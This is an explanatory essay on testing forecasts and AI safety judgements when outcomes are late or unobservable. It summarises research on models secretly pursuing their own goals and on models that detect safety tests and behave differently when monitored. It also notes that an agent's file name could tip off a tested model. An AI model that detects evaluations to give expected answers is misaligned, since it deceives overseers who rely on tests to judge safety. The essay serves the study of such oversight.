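Nobody can prove today that a central bank will cut rates next month, but we will know after the meeting. A single outcome is little evidence for or against a forecast of 90%, as the first example showed. But suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each and only six of them happen. If the events were independent and the forecasts were right, six or fewer would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The tester therefore has evidence against the forecasts, even if the forecaster has never broken a consistency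 rule.

The calculation fails if the events depend on each other. A rate cut, cheaper mortgages and a weaker currency may all follow from the same fall in inflation, so forecasts about them tend to succeed or fail together. Ten such forecasts may give the tester little more evidence than one. Questions about unrelated subjects, or about the same subject over many years, provide better evidence.

Developers may also replace the model before the outcomes are known. A tester can avoid the wait by asking a new model about events that happened after its training data ended, as Paleka and colleagues did, as long as the model can't look up the answers. This doesn't help with questions about the distant future, which may have no similar past events to test on.

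Acting on a prediction sometimes prevents anyone from observing the outcome, as when a judge refuses bail. If a model wrongly rates a group of defendants as dangerous and judges keep them all in jail, the records will show outcomes only for the people it rated safe, and may make the model look accurate.

A coherent but false theory can also survive for decades before an experiment contradicts it. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up this idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that scientists correct their mistakes mainly because later work keeps testing earlier ideas. They add that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

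### Work with no usable outcome

For some work, the outcome arrives too late to be useful. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. The decision depends on an estimate of the probability that the system is secretly pursuing its own goal. If the estimate is wrong, people may find out only through the catastrophe that the research was supposed to prevent.

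Researchers must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody must then judge what this evidence implies about the system in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning that they have no clear standard of success and people tend to make systematic errors on them.

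Consistently good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, because a model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says the AI Security Institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

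Combining the evidence is difficult even when each study is sound. Suppose ten studies look for a dangerous tendency, and each has a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would make all ten fail, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 10%. In both cases, ten reassuring studies would agree with each other, so comparing their results would reveal no contradiction.

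Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse. Copies of the same model share training and blind spots, and they can produce more research than people have time to review properly. Training on human approval also leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

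This is an argument about future systems rather than a measurement. Current models often misbehave in ways that people can catch, which lets safety researchers test whether their methods work. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that the same methods will be enough for systems more capable than the people checking them.

They suggest practising on tasks with known answers that the agent or its reviewers don't have. Researchers could give an agent the early notes from a project that finished after its training data ended, then compare its conclusions with the project's. They could also have non-experts review work that experts can grade. These exercises would show which review methods catch mistakes that experts recognise, but they can't reveal mistakes that the experts also make.
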